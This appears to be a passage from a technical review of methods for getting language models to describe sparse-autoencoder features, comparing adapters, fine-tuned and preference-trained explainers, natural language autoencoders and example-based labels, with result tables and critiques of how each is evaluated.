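Each training step still takes a lot of compute, even though there are few values to learn. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) explains that, in a similar technique for models that process images, the error has to travel back through every frozen layer to reach the inserted vector, which is the only thing training can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, uses the same backward pass but adds small trainable matrices inside every layer, so it has far more influence over what the model does.

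Pepper and colleagues trained rank-4 LoRA versions on the same data and evaluated them the same way. On Goodfire's features, 62.3% of the texts written from the LoRA model's descriptions activated the feature, compared with 59.2% for the adapter. They call the performance comparable, which it was on topics, but the difference on features is about three and a half times its standard error, so LoRA probably has a small advantage on features. For most purposes, leaving the model unchanged is worth losing three points.

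However, freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that an answer comes from the vector. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this with a model that had learned a shuffled set of facts about people, such as their countries and favourite sports. When a frozen Llama model read that model's activations, its answers matched the original sport in 41% of cases. A fine-tuned reader's answers matched the original country in 94%. Both readers supplied facts from their own knowledge that the activations should not have contained.

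## Fine-tuning a model to describe injected features

Unlike an adapter, fine-tuning changes the model that answers the question. It usually involves two models, an explainer and the unchanged target model that the feature comes from. The explainer starts as a copy of the target or of a closely related model, and learns to describe directions inserted into it.

### Learning to reproduce existing labels

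Li and colleagues trained explainers for the SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. They put a feature's decoder direction in place of a token embedding, between two marker tokens, in one of six short prompts that also give the feature's layer. They train the explainer to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label, using the same cross-entropy loss that Pepper and colleagues use for adapters, but updating the explainer's own weights.

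The features came from 31 layers, and Li and colleagues held out 50 from each layer for testing. They also tested two kinds of vector that were absent from training: full activations from web text, and the difference between the activations of two sentences about different subjects, such as Paris and Rome. Such a difference is much like a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. All scores in the table are out of 100.

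| Source of the description | Judge, held-out features | Simulation, held-out features | Simulation, full activations | Simulation, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained model, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Existing label | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

On held-out features, the fine-tuned explainer beats the untrained model by 36 points when scored by the judge, but by 9 when scored by the simulator. Some of the 36-point gap probably reflects wording, since the fine-tuned explainer has learned to write like a Neuronpedia label while the untrained model writes dictionary definitions. The simulator may favour that style too, but the score it gives depends on how well its predictions match real activations.

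The explainer scored slightly higher on simulation than the labels it learned from. This is possible if many of the errors in those labels are unsystematic, because a model that learns from many noisy labels can average such errors out.

The comparison with the nearest training feature shows that the explainer does more than repeat the closest label, but it doesn't rule out that the explainer blends the labels of several close features. The scores on activation differences are better evidence of a general skill, because those vectors didn't come from an SAE.

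When trained on 0.8% of the full training set (1,024 features per layer, or about 32,000 in all), the explainer reached 71% of its final judge score and 80% of its final simulation score. Its simulation score was slightly higher than that of the lookup with all the data, at about 36 points to 33.7, but its judge score was about four points lower. Li and colleagues describe the two methods' results as roughly equal.

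The layer number in the prompt has little effect on the answer. When Li and colleagues removed it or replaced it with a wrong one, about three-quarters of the first ten tokens stayed the same. They suggest that SAEs at different layers use roughly similar spaces, which would fit the success of inserting features at layers they didn't come from. Alternatively, the explainer may be able to tell the layer from the vector. In a related task, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to identify the token and the block of layers that an inserted activation came from, given the source text. It was right 98.7% of the time.

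The type of vector matters more. In early experiments, explainers struggled with features from parts of the model other than the residual stream. Li and colleagues suspect that a vector has to enter the explainer at the same type of location it came from, and here vectors enter at the embedding layer, which is the start of the residual stream. Someone with an SAE trained inside an MLP shouldn't expect this set-up to work without changes.

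In a smaller replication on Gemma 2 9B, scores were lower but the methods ranked in the same order. The judge gave 24 to the best of five untrained attempts, about 33 to the lookup and 43 to the fine-tuned copy. For both target models, a fine-tuned copy of the target described the target's features better than an unrelated model with the same training did.

### Training only the layers above the injection

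Meng and colleagues freeze every layer of Gemma 3 up to and including the one where they add the vector, and train the later layers, the final normalisation and the output matrix. The frozen layers never process the vector, so training them would do little to help the model describe it. Training them could also shift the activations at the injection layer away from those the SAE was fitted to.

They are stricter about labels than Li and colleagues, because a manual check of 200 random features found that only 11.5% had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. A judge model, Qwen3 30B, therefore reads each feature's label and up to 12 of its top examples. It rates the consistency of the examples and the specificity of the label on five-point scales, then marks which examples the label fits. A second, stricter pass uses the first eight examples. A feature and its label enter the training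 set if both ratings are at least 4 and the label fits at least seven of the eight examples.

The test features had to pass the same filter, so the results apply only to the minority of features that have a recognisable pattern and a good label. Results would probably be worse for randomly chosen features. The percentages also can't be compared with those of Li and colleagues, who didn't filter their labels and used a graded score.

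The next table shows agreement with existing labels after training on 12,000 pairs. Each cell shows the result of a separate explainer for a separate SAE, and depth is the approximate position of the injection layer in the model.

| Model | 26% depth | 50% depth | 65% depth | 85% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% | 18.7% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
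| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% | 39.4% | 40.3% | 24.5% |

Larger models do better at every depth. Having more layers after the injection can't fully explain this. When the injection is at 85% depth, the 27B model has eight layers left and reaches 24.5%, while the 1B model with an injection at 26% depth has 18 left and reaches 19.6%.

The drop with later injection is harder to interpret because, in this design, injecting later also leaves fewer layers to train, which gives the explainer less capacity to learn the task.

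Meng and colleagues varied the number of training pairs for the 27B model at layer 16. One of their test sets contains 200 features from the start of the dictionary. These are Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct activations from only the first part of the dictionary, so the early features tend to be the most broadly useful.

| Training pairs | Ordinary test features | Strictest label filter | Early features, strictest filter |
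|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 6,000 | 41.8% | 44.2% | 76.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 24,000 | 51.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The first 1,500 pairs account for most of the improvement. After that, each doubling of the training pairs adds about three points on the ordinary features. For early features, 1,500 pairs are nearly as good as 48,000, so someone who only wants to label the most general features in a dictionary needs few pairs.

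Some of the later gains might come from near-duplicates. A dictionary of 262,000 features is likely to contain many variants of the same concept. A test feature that isn't in the training set can still have a near-duplicate there, and this becomes more likely as the training set grows. Meng and colleagues don't report a lookup like the one Li and colleagues used, which would show how much near-duplicates contribute.

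The trained 27B explainer did better on ordinary features from an unseen dictionary of 65,000 features than on those from the dictionary it was trained on. It did worse on the unseen dictionary's early features, with 56.5% agreement compared with 80.5% for the training dictionary, so the smaller dictionary is not simply easier. Both dictionaries break down the same activations, so many of their features probably point in similar directions, which makes this a fairly mild test.

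The earlier results for features from smaller models, which are passed to the 27B explainer through a linear map, showed the same pattern on the other two test sets. The explainer did slightly better than a fine-tuned 1B model and clearly worse than a fine-tuned 4B model. Fitting the map requires no labels, but Meng and colleagues used the labels of 200 features to choose which version to keep.

The largest training runs took only about two hours on four A100 processors, so it is surprising that Meng and colleagues didn't repeat any of them.

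### Rewarding descriptions that activate the feature

A model trained to imitate labels also learns their mistakes, because the training treats a fluent but wrong label as correct. He et al. therefore use labels only for the first stage of training, and then train on the feature's real activations.

Their explainer is the instruction-tuned version of the target model. They add the direction to a placeholder after the second layer and fine-tune with LoRA. In the supervised first stage, the explainer learns from the Neuronpedia labels of 10,000 to 40,000 features, depending on the SAE. The next stage builds pairs of better and worse descriptions:

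1. Take 5,000 or 10,000 features that the first stage did not use, and have the explainer write six descriptions of each, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Give each description to another model, which writes four texts of 15 to 30 words that express it.
3. Run the texts through the target model. The description's score is the highest activation of the feature on any of the four texts.
4. Drop the feature if its best score is below a threshold chosen for that layer, or if the worst description scores less than 10% below the best.
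5. Make the description with the highest score the preferred one.
6. Among the descriptions that score at least 15% lower, make the one with the highest score the rejected one. If there are none, reject the description with the lowest score.

If the six descriptions score 28, 25, 22, 12, 6 and 0, the one scoring 28 is preferred and the one scoring 22 is rejected, because 25 is too close to 28. Under this rule, a rejected description can activate the feature quite strongly, as it does here, although He et al. describe their negative examples as plausible descriptions that don't activate it.

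Choosing such close pairs teaches the explainer fine distinctions, but it also makes the pairs noisy. Imagine that two descriptions are equally good, and that each text activates the feature by a random amount spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The probability that the lower of the two scores falls at least 15% below the higher is

$$0.85^4 \approx 0.52.$$

Even if all six descriptions of a feature were equally good, more than 99% of the features that pass the activation threshold would still produce a pair. Some of the preferences are therefore due to chance, and the method relies on thousands of pairs to average out that noise.

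The training itself uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with its injected direction, $y_w$ is the preferred description and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the explainer in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of the round. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the explainer raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to the frozen copy by more than it raises that of $y_l$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the explainer closer to that copy.

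He and colleagues run two rounds. In the second, the improved explainer writes new candidates, mostly for the same features as before, and these form new pairs. On one A100, each training stage takes about an hour for the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models. Building the pairs takes three to four hours per round, because every feature needs 24 generated texts.

On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the explainer with only supervised training scored lowest. The first preference round raised the strict hit rate by 26%, the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5 points, and the second round improved all three again. For one feature, the supervised explainer wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts based on that description passed the strict activation test. After one round, the description mentioned shipbuilding and what became of the ships, and 80%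 of the texts passed. After two rounds, it also included the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all of them passed. He and colleagues chose this example to show the effect, so typical improvements are probably smaller.

On Gemma 2 9B, they inserted every direction after the second layer, whichever layer it came from, and the input score was still above 80% for features from 70% and 90% of the way through the model. The low agreement that Meng and colleagues found at late layers is therefore probably due more to injecting late than to the features being hard to describe. This evidence is indirect because the two papers use different models and scores.

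One drawback is that, for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two training stages together use 92% of the features in each dictionary, which leaves few for the explainer to label. Training on fewer features seems possible, since four runs in a separate test with 61% of a Gemma dictionary gave similar scores. He et al. don't test whether an explainer works on a second dictionary. If it did, using so many features for training would be easier to justify.

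#### Training on the measure used for evaluation

The reward in the preference rounds is the feature's activation on texts written from the description. The main evaluation also has a model write texts from the description and checks whether the feature activates strongly on them. For the evaluation, He et al. use a different writing prompt and features held out from training. This guards against the explainer memorising particular features or depending on one prompt, but the reward and the evaluation still measure nearly the same thing.

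An explainer could do well on both by packing trigger words into its descriptions. One description of a feature for Dart, a programming language, lists the name of a library, a file path, a class and two technical terms. The text generated from it includes all of them and reaches an activation of 135.5, compared with a highest recorded activation of 80.6. The description could be exactly right, but a text crowded with trigger words can produce an unusually high activation even if the feature is about something broader.

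The reward also uses only the highest activation among four texts, so it doesn't penalise a description for missing most of the feature's range. Detection scoring on real texts would reveal such omissions, but He and colleagues don't report detection scores.

Tests less closely related to the reward suggest that the improvement isn't just an artefact of training on it. The output score also rose, though much less than the input score, and human annotators picked out activating texts more accurately with these descriptions than with existing labels. The smaller gain in output score makes sense because the preference rounds contain no information about what the feature makes the model write. This may also be why the output score falls steadily towards the last layers of Gemma 2 9B while the input score holds up.

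### Training without feature labels

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a model to describe ordinary activations without using any feature labels. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$. The reconstructor receives only the text and has to recover the activation. Training minimises

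$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. A good text is therefore one from which the reconstructor can work out what the activation was.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense and training was unstable. They therefore train both models with supervision first. They cut texts off at random points, take the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same texts.

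They measure quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it is perfect:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

Initial supervised training reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The objective does not require $z$ to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The supervised training and a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text prevent this. The descriptions usually get the general theme right, but they do contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbalizer may name a king whom the text never mentions.

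In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave SAE decoder directions to a verbalizer of this kind for Gemma 3 27B, without modifying the verbalizer or the directions. It produced "passable explanations for some SAE features", which sometimes matched the top-activating texts and sometimes the existing labels as well. They call the work "super unscientific", give no success rate and say they don't know why it works.

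A verbalizer trained on activations could plausibly describe decoder directions too. An activation is approximately a sum of decoder directions, so the training data already contains most of them, mixed with others. Li and colleagues found that the reverse works, as their explainer was trained on decoder directions and could then describe full activations. Injection strength is also less of a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length one and multiply it by a fixed constant, so a decoder direction of length one is injected at exactly the same strength as the training activations.

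The main difference is that a decoder direction lacks everything else an activation contains, including the large part that all activations at a layer share. One could add some of the layer's average activation to the direction and rescale the result, which would at least make it more like the training data. Random directions are an essential control because the verbalizer has learned to write fluent paragraphs about a text, and will presumably write one even when there was no text and the vector means nothing.

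False details are also harder to catch in descriptions of decoder directions than in descriptions of ordinary activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, but a decoder direction has none. Repeated sampling can show which claims are stable, but a stable claim may just be one the verbalizer tends to make whatever the input.

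Lin and Chanin see two advantages over example-based explanation. The verbalizer is cheaper to run than a frontier model, and users don't have to decide how to word the prompt or which examples to show. The second advantage is smaller than it seems, because similar decisions went into the training. The verbalizer writes in short paragraphs, a style it kept from the initial supervised training. In the released version, the first two paragraphs describe the wider context and the third describes the token itself, so someone labelling a feature may want to read the third first.

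They also tried two ways of scoring existing labels with the autoencoder. The first compared text embeddings of the label and the verbalizer's description. This worked "okay", and slightly better with only the last paragraph of the description. The resulting score can't be used to evaluate the verbalizer, since it treats the verbalizer's description as correct. The second used the reconstructor to turn the label into a vector and compared that vector with the decoder direction, but the similarity was almost always very low.

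A low similarity is what one would expect even for a correct label, because the reconstructor produces a whole activation. If the part common to all activations is four times as long as the feature's part, and at right angles to it, the cosine with the feature's direction is only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4^2}} \approx 0.24.$$

Subtracting the reconstruction of a neutral text should remove much of the common part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a similar subtraction for steering. They took a description of the model's plan to end a couplet with "rabbit", changed it to be about a mouse, reconstructed both versions and steered with the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. The reconstructor can therefore capture some differences in meaning well enough to affect the model, but nobody has shown that the subtraction works for scoring feature labels.

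### Whether it is still self-explanation

The four systems differ in which weights they change and in what they count as a good description.

| Source | Weights that change | What training rewards | Vectors used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The whole model, or LoRA | Matching the existing label | Features from 31 layers |
| Meng and colleagues | Layers above the injection | Matching a filtered label | Features from one SAE |
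| He and colleagues | LoRA | Matching the label, then activating the feature | Features from one SAE |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Verbalizer and reconstructor | Recovering the activation | Ordinary activations from one layer |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because the explainer changes during training while the target stays fixed. They think explaining the original model is more useful than keeping to the strict definition. This is reasonable if the aim is to label features, because the feature still belongs to the unmodified model and the description can be tested there.

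The explainer may not need to be a copy of the target. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with different weights, described the features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as the fine-tuned copy did. The judge gave it 77.0 and the copy 76.2. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have very similar activations. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, the instruction-tuned version scored 57 and the copy of the target scored 43. Sharing the target's activation space and being good at following the task seem to matter most. The explainers of He and colleagues also fit this pattern, since they are instruction-tuned models that explain features of base models.

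Training on labels also changes what the model's answer is evidence of. An untrained model's answer is evidence, however unreliable, of how that model interprets the direction, whereas a model trained on Neuronpedia labels has learned to predict what another language model would write after reading the feature's top examples. If those labels routinely omit what a feature does to the output, the explainer learns to omit it too, even though the decoder direction is the part that affects the output. The activation reward doesn't correct this, because it also depends only on which texts activate the feature. Reconstruction avoids the problem in principle, but the verbalizer starts from summaries of the preceding text, so its descriptions may still favour the input over the effect on the output.

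None of this rules out fine-tuning a model to label a dictionary of features, provided that its descriptions do well on tests of both what activates each feature and what the feature promotes. But a fine-tuned explainer is weak evidence that a model can report on its own internal states, and an experiment with frozen weights is much more relevant to that claim.

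## How the answers compare with explanations from top-activating examples

Most researchers label features by having a model read the texts that activate them. Self-explanation is worth adding only if it is more accurate, requires less compute, or makes mistakes on different features. Whether it appears more accurate depends heavily on the quality of the labels it is compared with.

### The 2024 comparison

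Llama 70B judged that the answers in *Self-explaining SAE features* agreed with the Neuronpedia label for about 51% of features, or 54% for the top three answers alone. The test covered half the features of a layer-6 SAE for Gemma 2B and left out those with low self-similarity.

The two methods disagreed on the other half of the features. To see which explanation was right, the authors picked 100 of these features at random and checked both explanations by hand. They used two standards, one more lenient, to handle cases like a feature that activates most strongly on the word "compile" and more weakly on its synonyms. The label from top-activating examples named the word, while self-explanation gave its broader meaning. The lenient standard gives more credit to broader explanations like this one.

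| Verdict on 100 disagreements | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 29 |
| Both right, but the right answer was outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Only self-explanation right | 33 | 20 |
| Only the label right | 9 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Feature hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

When answers outside the top three are counted, self-explanation was right for 68 features and the label for 44 under the lenient standard. Under the strict standard, self-explanation was right for 59 and the label for 60. The top three answers alone included a right one for 63 features under the lenient standard and 49 under the strict one.

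These are the hard cases. If both explanations were right wherever the judge found agreement, self-explanation would be right for about 84% of all features and the labels for 73% under the lenient standard. Under the strict standard, each would be right for about 80%.

The hand grades look noisy, though. The stricter standard applied only to self-explanation, yet the number of correct labels rose from 44 to 60. The number of features with both explanations right also rose, from 35 to 39, which a stricter test alone can't cause. Some of the 24-feature lead under the lenient standard may therefore come from noise in how the authors graded the labels.

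The labels were also weak, since GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few examples per feature. But self-explanation got credit if any of 32 answers was right, and a user would still have to find that answer. The post concludes that self-explanation may be at least as accurate as the labels, but doesn't confidently recommend using it instead.

### Hit rates and detection against existing labels

Pepper and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, in which every method had six candidate explanations and the winner was scored a second time. The table gives the share of generated texts that activated the feature. The adapter in each row is the best of those trained on labels from the same set of SAEs.

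| Features | Untrained | Six copies of the label | Label and five paraphrases | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire | 48.1% | 50.0% | 60.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire | 36.4% | 50.8% | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 30.1% | 36.6% | 41.1% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 28.5% | 32.6% | 39.1% | 38.9% |

On the 70B model, the untrained answers look about as good as the labels but score 12 points below the paraphrased labels. In the other rows, they score 11 to 20 points below the paraphrased labels. The paraphrased labels are the fairer comparison because, like the untrained method, they provide six different candidates.

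The adapter beats the paraphrased labels by 9 points on the 70B model and by 3 to 5 points on the 8B model, and ties with them on Gemma. Most of its advantage seems to come from describing features more reliably, rather than from describing features that the labels miss altogether. On the 70B model, 83.2% of features got at least one hit with the adapter and 79.8% with the paraphrased labels. On Goodfire's 8B features, the paraphrased labels were slightly ahead, at 89.5% to 87.7%.

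In the two Goodfire rows, the untrained method scores 12 points higher on the larger model and the adapter scores 10 points higher, while the existing labels score almost the same on both models. This suggests that self-explanation improves with a larger model, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and their SAEs and labels also differ.

Detection scoring is less favourable to the adapter. On the 70B model, the scale and bias adapter had an $F_1$ score of 0.760, compared with 0.701 for the paraphrased labels, 0.673 for the labels and 0.538 for the untrained answers. On Llama Scope, the best adapter tied the original labels at 0.722, and the untrained method reached 0.577. The adapter with the highest hit rate on Llama Scope, 47.6%, had trained on Goodfire's labels, and its detection score was 0.677. Choosing that adapter for its hit rate would therefore give descriptions that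 are worse than the original labels for recognising activating texts.

Generation scoring may also slightly favour the adapter's descriptions, because the model under study both produces them and writes the test texts from them. Detection scoring may slightly favour the labels made from top-activating examples, because it uses real texts of the kind the labeller was given. Nobody has measured either effect, though having a different model write the test texts would be an easy way to measure the first.

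### Feature 41101 and learning from noisy labels

The event-handling feature, number 41101 in Goodfire's SAE, is an extreme case of the adapter's advantage. Its label, about completing a code snippet, had a hit rate of 2%. The untrained answers had hit rates of at most 17%, and the adapter's had 98 to 100%.

The adapter had not trained on this feature, so it could not have memorised the answer. The separate adapter trained on labels in capitals gave a similar answer, "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING", at two neighbouring strengths. The untrained answer about detecting events was already partly right, which suggests that the frozen model could interpret the direction and that training made its wording more precise and less dependent on strength.

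Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the feature. For 30 of 4,541 held-out Goodfire features (0.7%) and 87 of 3,243 Llama Scope features (2.7%), no text written from the label or its paraphrases activated the feature, while all ten texts written from at least one self-explanation did. They do not report how often the opposite happened, with a label succeeding where the adapter failed.

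An adapter can produce better labels than the ones it learned from. Pepper and colleagues compare this to regression, where a fitted line can be closer to the truth than most of the data points. Suppose 100 features have similar directions and the same meaning. Forty of them have the right label, in much the same words, and the other 60 each have a different wrong label. An adapter too simple to memorise individual features lowers its loss by matching how often each label occurs, so it gives the right label a probability of 40% and each wrong one 1%. When the model generates the most probable answer, it gives the right label for all 100 features, including the 60 with wrong labels.

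If the 60 wrong labels were identical, the adapter would instead be wrong about all 100. 51 features share the wrong label given to feature 41101, so it is a repeated error of this kind. The adapter avoided it here, perhaps because the direction represented events clearly enough. At the lowest strength, where the direction has the least influence, the adapter trained on capitals fell back on a vague label about the assistant.

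Top-activating examples and their labels contain plenty of noise to average out. Meng and colleagues checked 200 Gemma 3 27B features by hand and found no coherent pattern in the top examples of 155. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so the labeller missed the pattern about half the time even when there was one. A better labeller might not help with the 155 features without a pattern, and it is unclear whether a description of the direction would be any better.

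### Labels written by GPT-5 and Claude

Pepper and colleagues compare their adapters only with the kind of labels used to train them. He and colleagues tested their trained explainer against labels from stronger models, which are harder to beat. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these labels from top-activating texts, for 300 held-out features in each layer. Each cell of the table lists the explainer's result, then the better of the other two models' results.

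| Model and layer | Strict hit rate | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 46.1 / 40.0 | 77.3 / 77.0 | 71.0 / 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 54.5 / 49.4 | 84.3 / 86.3 | 72.3 / 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 58.4 / 55.7 | 68.0 / 63.3 | 76.0 / 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 52.3 / 49.7 | 77.7 / 77.3 | 77.0 / 75.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 53.6 / 44.4 | 82.7 / 73.3 | 67.7 / 62.3 |
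| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 26.6 / 18.8 | 51.0 / 46.7 | 38.3 / 40.0 |

The explainer has the best hit rate in all six rows. It loses on the input score at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and two of its five wins on that score are by a single feature out of 300. It loses on the output score at layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, where every method is close to the 33% expected from guessing. In two of the rows, its descriptions led to slightly higher activations on texts that were meant not to activate the feature, though those activations were tiny.

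He and colleagues tested whether the differences from GPT-5's labels were statistically significant at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The differences in hit rate (p = 0.0014) and input score (p = 0.046) were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the difference in output score (p = 0.058) narrowly missed it. The hit-rate test uses 52.5% for GPT-5's labels, but the main results give 54.5%, which would cut the lead over them from 5.9 points to 3.9. He and colleagues report no test against Claude's labels, which had a higher hit rate than GPT-5's in all six rows.

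The quality of the labeller matters a lot. At that layer, Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, had a hit rate of 33.9%, while Claude's labels reached 55.7%. The explainer added less than 3 points to Claude's rate. It added more on Gemma 2 27B, but a lead over weak labels is poor evidence that self-explanation is the better method.

The comparison also mixes two differences. The explainer is given the direction instead of examples, and unlike GPT-5 and Claude, it was trained on feedback about which descriptions activate the feature. This feedback seems to account for most of the lead. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the first preference round raised the explainer's input score by 20 points and the second raised it again, to 68%. The score after supervised training alone must therefore have been below 48%, lower than the default labels' 49% and far lower than GPT-5's 63.3%.

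Feedback can also improve labels written from examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels from the research group Transluce, which wrote several candidates for each neuron from its top examples and kept the one with the best simulation score. These labels had an input score of 89.8% on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 85.6% for ordinary example-based labels. A fairer test of SAEExplainer would let GPT-5 or Claude write six labels per feature and choose among them by activation.

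### Whether trigger words inflate the score

As described earlier, a text containing every trigger word on the explainer's list activated the feature for the Dart programming language far more strongly than any text on record. Neuronpedia's label for the feature was about web development and programming in general, and a text about an HTML button, written to match that label, did not activate it at all. The label is plainly too broad, but another difficulty is that its failure doesn't show the explainer's list is correct.

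The tests reward such lists to different degrees. For the input score, He and colleagues tell the writing model to include words from the explanation and to take the explanation literally, without generalising, so the test texts include any trigger it lists. The contrasting texts must be completely unrelated to the description, so the score doesn't test near misses, such as similar code in another language. For the output score, the judge looks for the explanation's literal words as well as its themes. A list of triggers also helps with the strict hit rate, because the prompt calls for sentences that activate the feature strongly, though it doesn't require the explanation's words.

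Suppose the Dart feature responds only to the word "package". Every text that contains the whole list would still activate it, so the description would score just as well as if the feature responded to Dart code in general. A few dozen extra texts could tell the two apart:

- texts that contain one item from the list each
- Dart code that contains none of the listed items
- code in other languages that uses the same technical terms

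If the feature activates on the Dart code without the listed items but not on the other languages, the first half of the description is right and the listed items are just examples. If only one item activates the feature, most of the description is wrong.

The human evaluation suggests that the lists are at least informative. For each of 50 features, three annotators picked which of two texts with similar meanings activated the feature. They averaged 43.7 correct answers with the explainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's labels, 37.3 with GPT's and 31.0 with the defaults. Guessing would give 25, so doubling the share of correct answers and subtracting one estimates how often a description let annotators identify the right text without guessing. The estimate is about 75% for the explainer, 63% for Claude's labels and 24% for the defaults.

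A list of triggers is therefore a legitimate explanation, as long as the feature responds to each of them. But the format gives the explainer's answers an advantage over labels that describe a feature in general terms. Asking GPT-5 and Claude to list triggers too would show how large that advantage is.

### Features of image models

Ferrando and colleagues compared the two methods using SAEs with 8,192 features, which they trained on the image-processing parts of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. For self-explanation, they added the feature's direction while the model processed a blank white image. For example-based explanation, they showed the model the five images on which the feature was most active, with the inactive areas masked out or the active ones highlighted by a heat map. They also combined the methods by adding the direction while the model processed the five images.

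None of this involved training the model to give descriptions. The results below are for the middle layer of Gemma 3's image encoder, with masked images.

| Score | Blank image and direction | Top five images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the active region | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.216 |
| AUC on generated images | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.788 |
| Activation on generated images | 0.324 | 0.330 | 0.461 |
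| CLIP similarity to top images | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.193 |

To measure the overlap, a separate model marks the part of each image that fits the description. The score is the area shared by the description and the feature, divided by the total area that either covers. Self-explanation ties with explanations from the top images on this measure and does worse on the others. The gap is wider with heat maps, where the top images reach an AUC of 0.791. It is also wider on InternVL3, where the top images with masks reach 0.768 and the blank image reaches 0.655.

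On both measures that use generated images, the combination did better than either method alone in every test. Adding the direction increases the feature's share of the model's representation of the images, which presumably makes it easier to tell which of the images' many shared properties the feature represents. On overlap, the blank image alone did better than the combination whenever the top images had heat maps, scoring 0.211 against 0.203 at this layer. At a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, the blank image alone also did better when the top images had masks. The combination also did better than top images chosen from the full image collection, where the gains from adding more images had levelled off after about 15,000.

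Self-explanation also avoided a mistake that the top images made more likely. If a feature represents branches, and most photographs with branches also show birds, a model shown those photographs tends to mention the bird. For one such feature, the top images led to "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank image led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. Using both gave "Flowering tree branch".

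To measure this bias, Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap between the two methods. They counted how often self-explanation described a background while the explanation from the top images described an animal. With heat maps, this happened for 125 of the 300 features in Gemma 3, or 42%. Adding the direction only reduced the count to 116. With masks, which hide most of the surroundings, the count was 23. These features are unusual, and the count by definition can't register this error for self-explanation, so the figures are weak evidence about features in general. They do suggest that masking the images reduces this bias more than adding the direction does.

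Labels of text features can have a similar bias. The label of feature 41101 describes what was going on in the conversation and misses the code that the feature responds to. Marking the active tokens helps, as masking does for images, but hiding the rest of a sentence would make it unreadable.

### Cost

The usual argument for self-explanation is that it needs neither a corpus nor a larger model. Whether it is cheaper depends on the number of features $F$ that one wants to explain:

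$$\text{cost}_{\text{examples}} = C + rF, \qquad \text{cost}_{\text{self}} = T + sF.$$

Here $C$ is the compute needed to run the corpus through the model and the SAE, $r$ to have a model read one feature's examples, $T$ to train an adapter or explainer, and $s$ to ask about one direction. $T$ is zero for untrained self-explanation.

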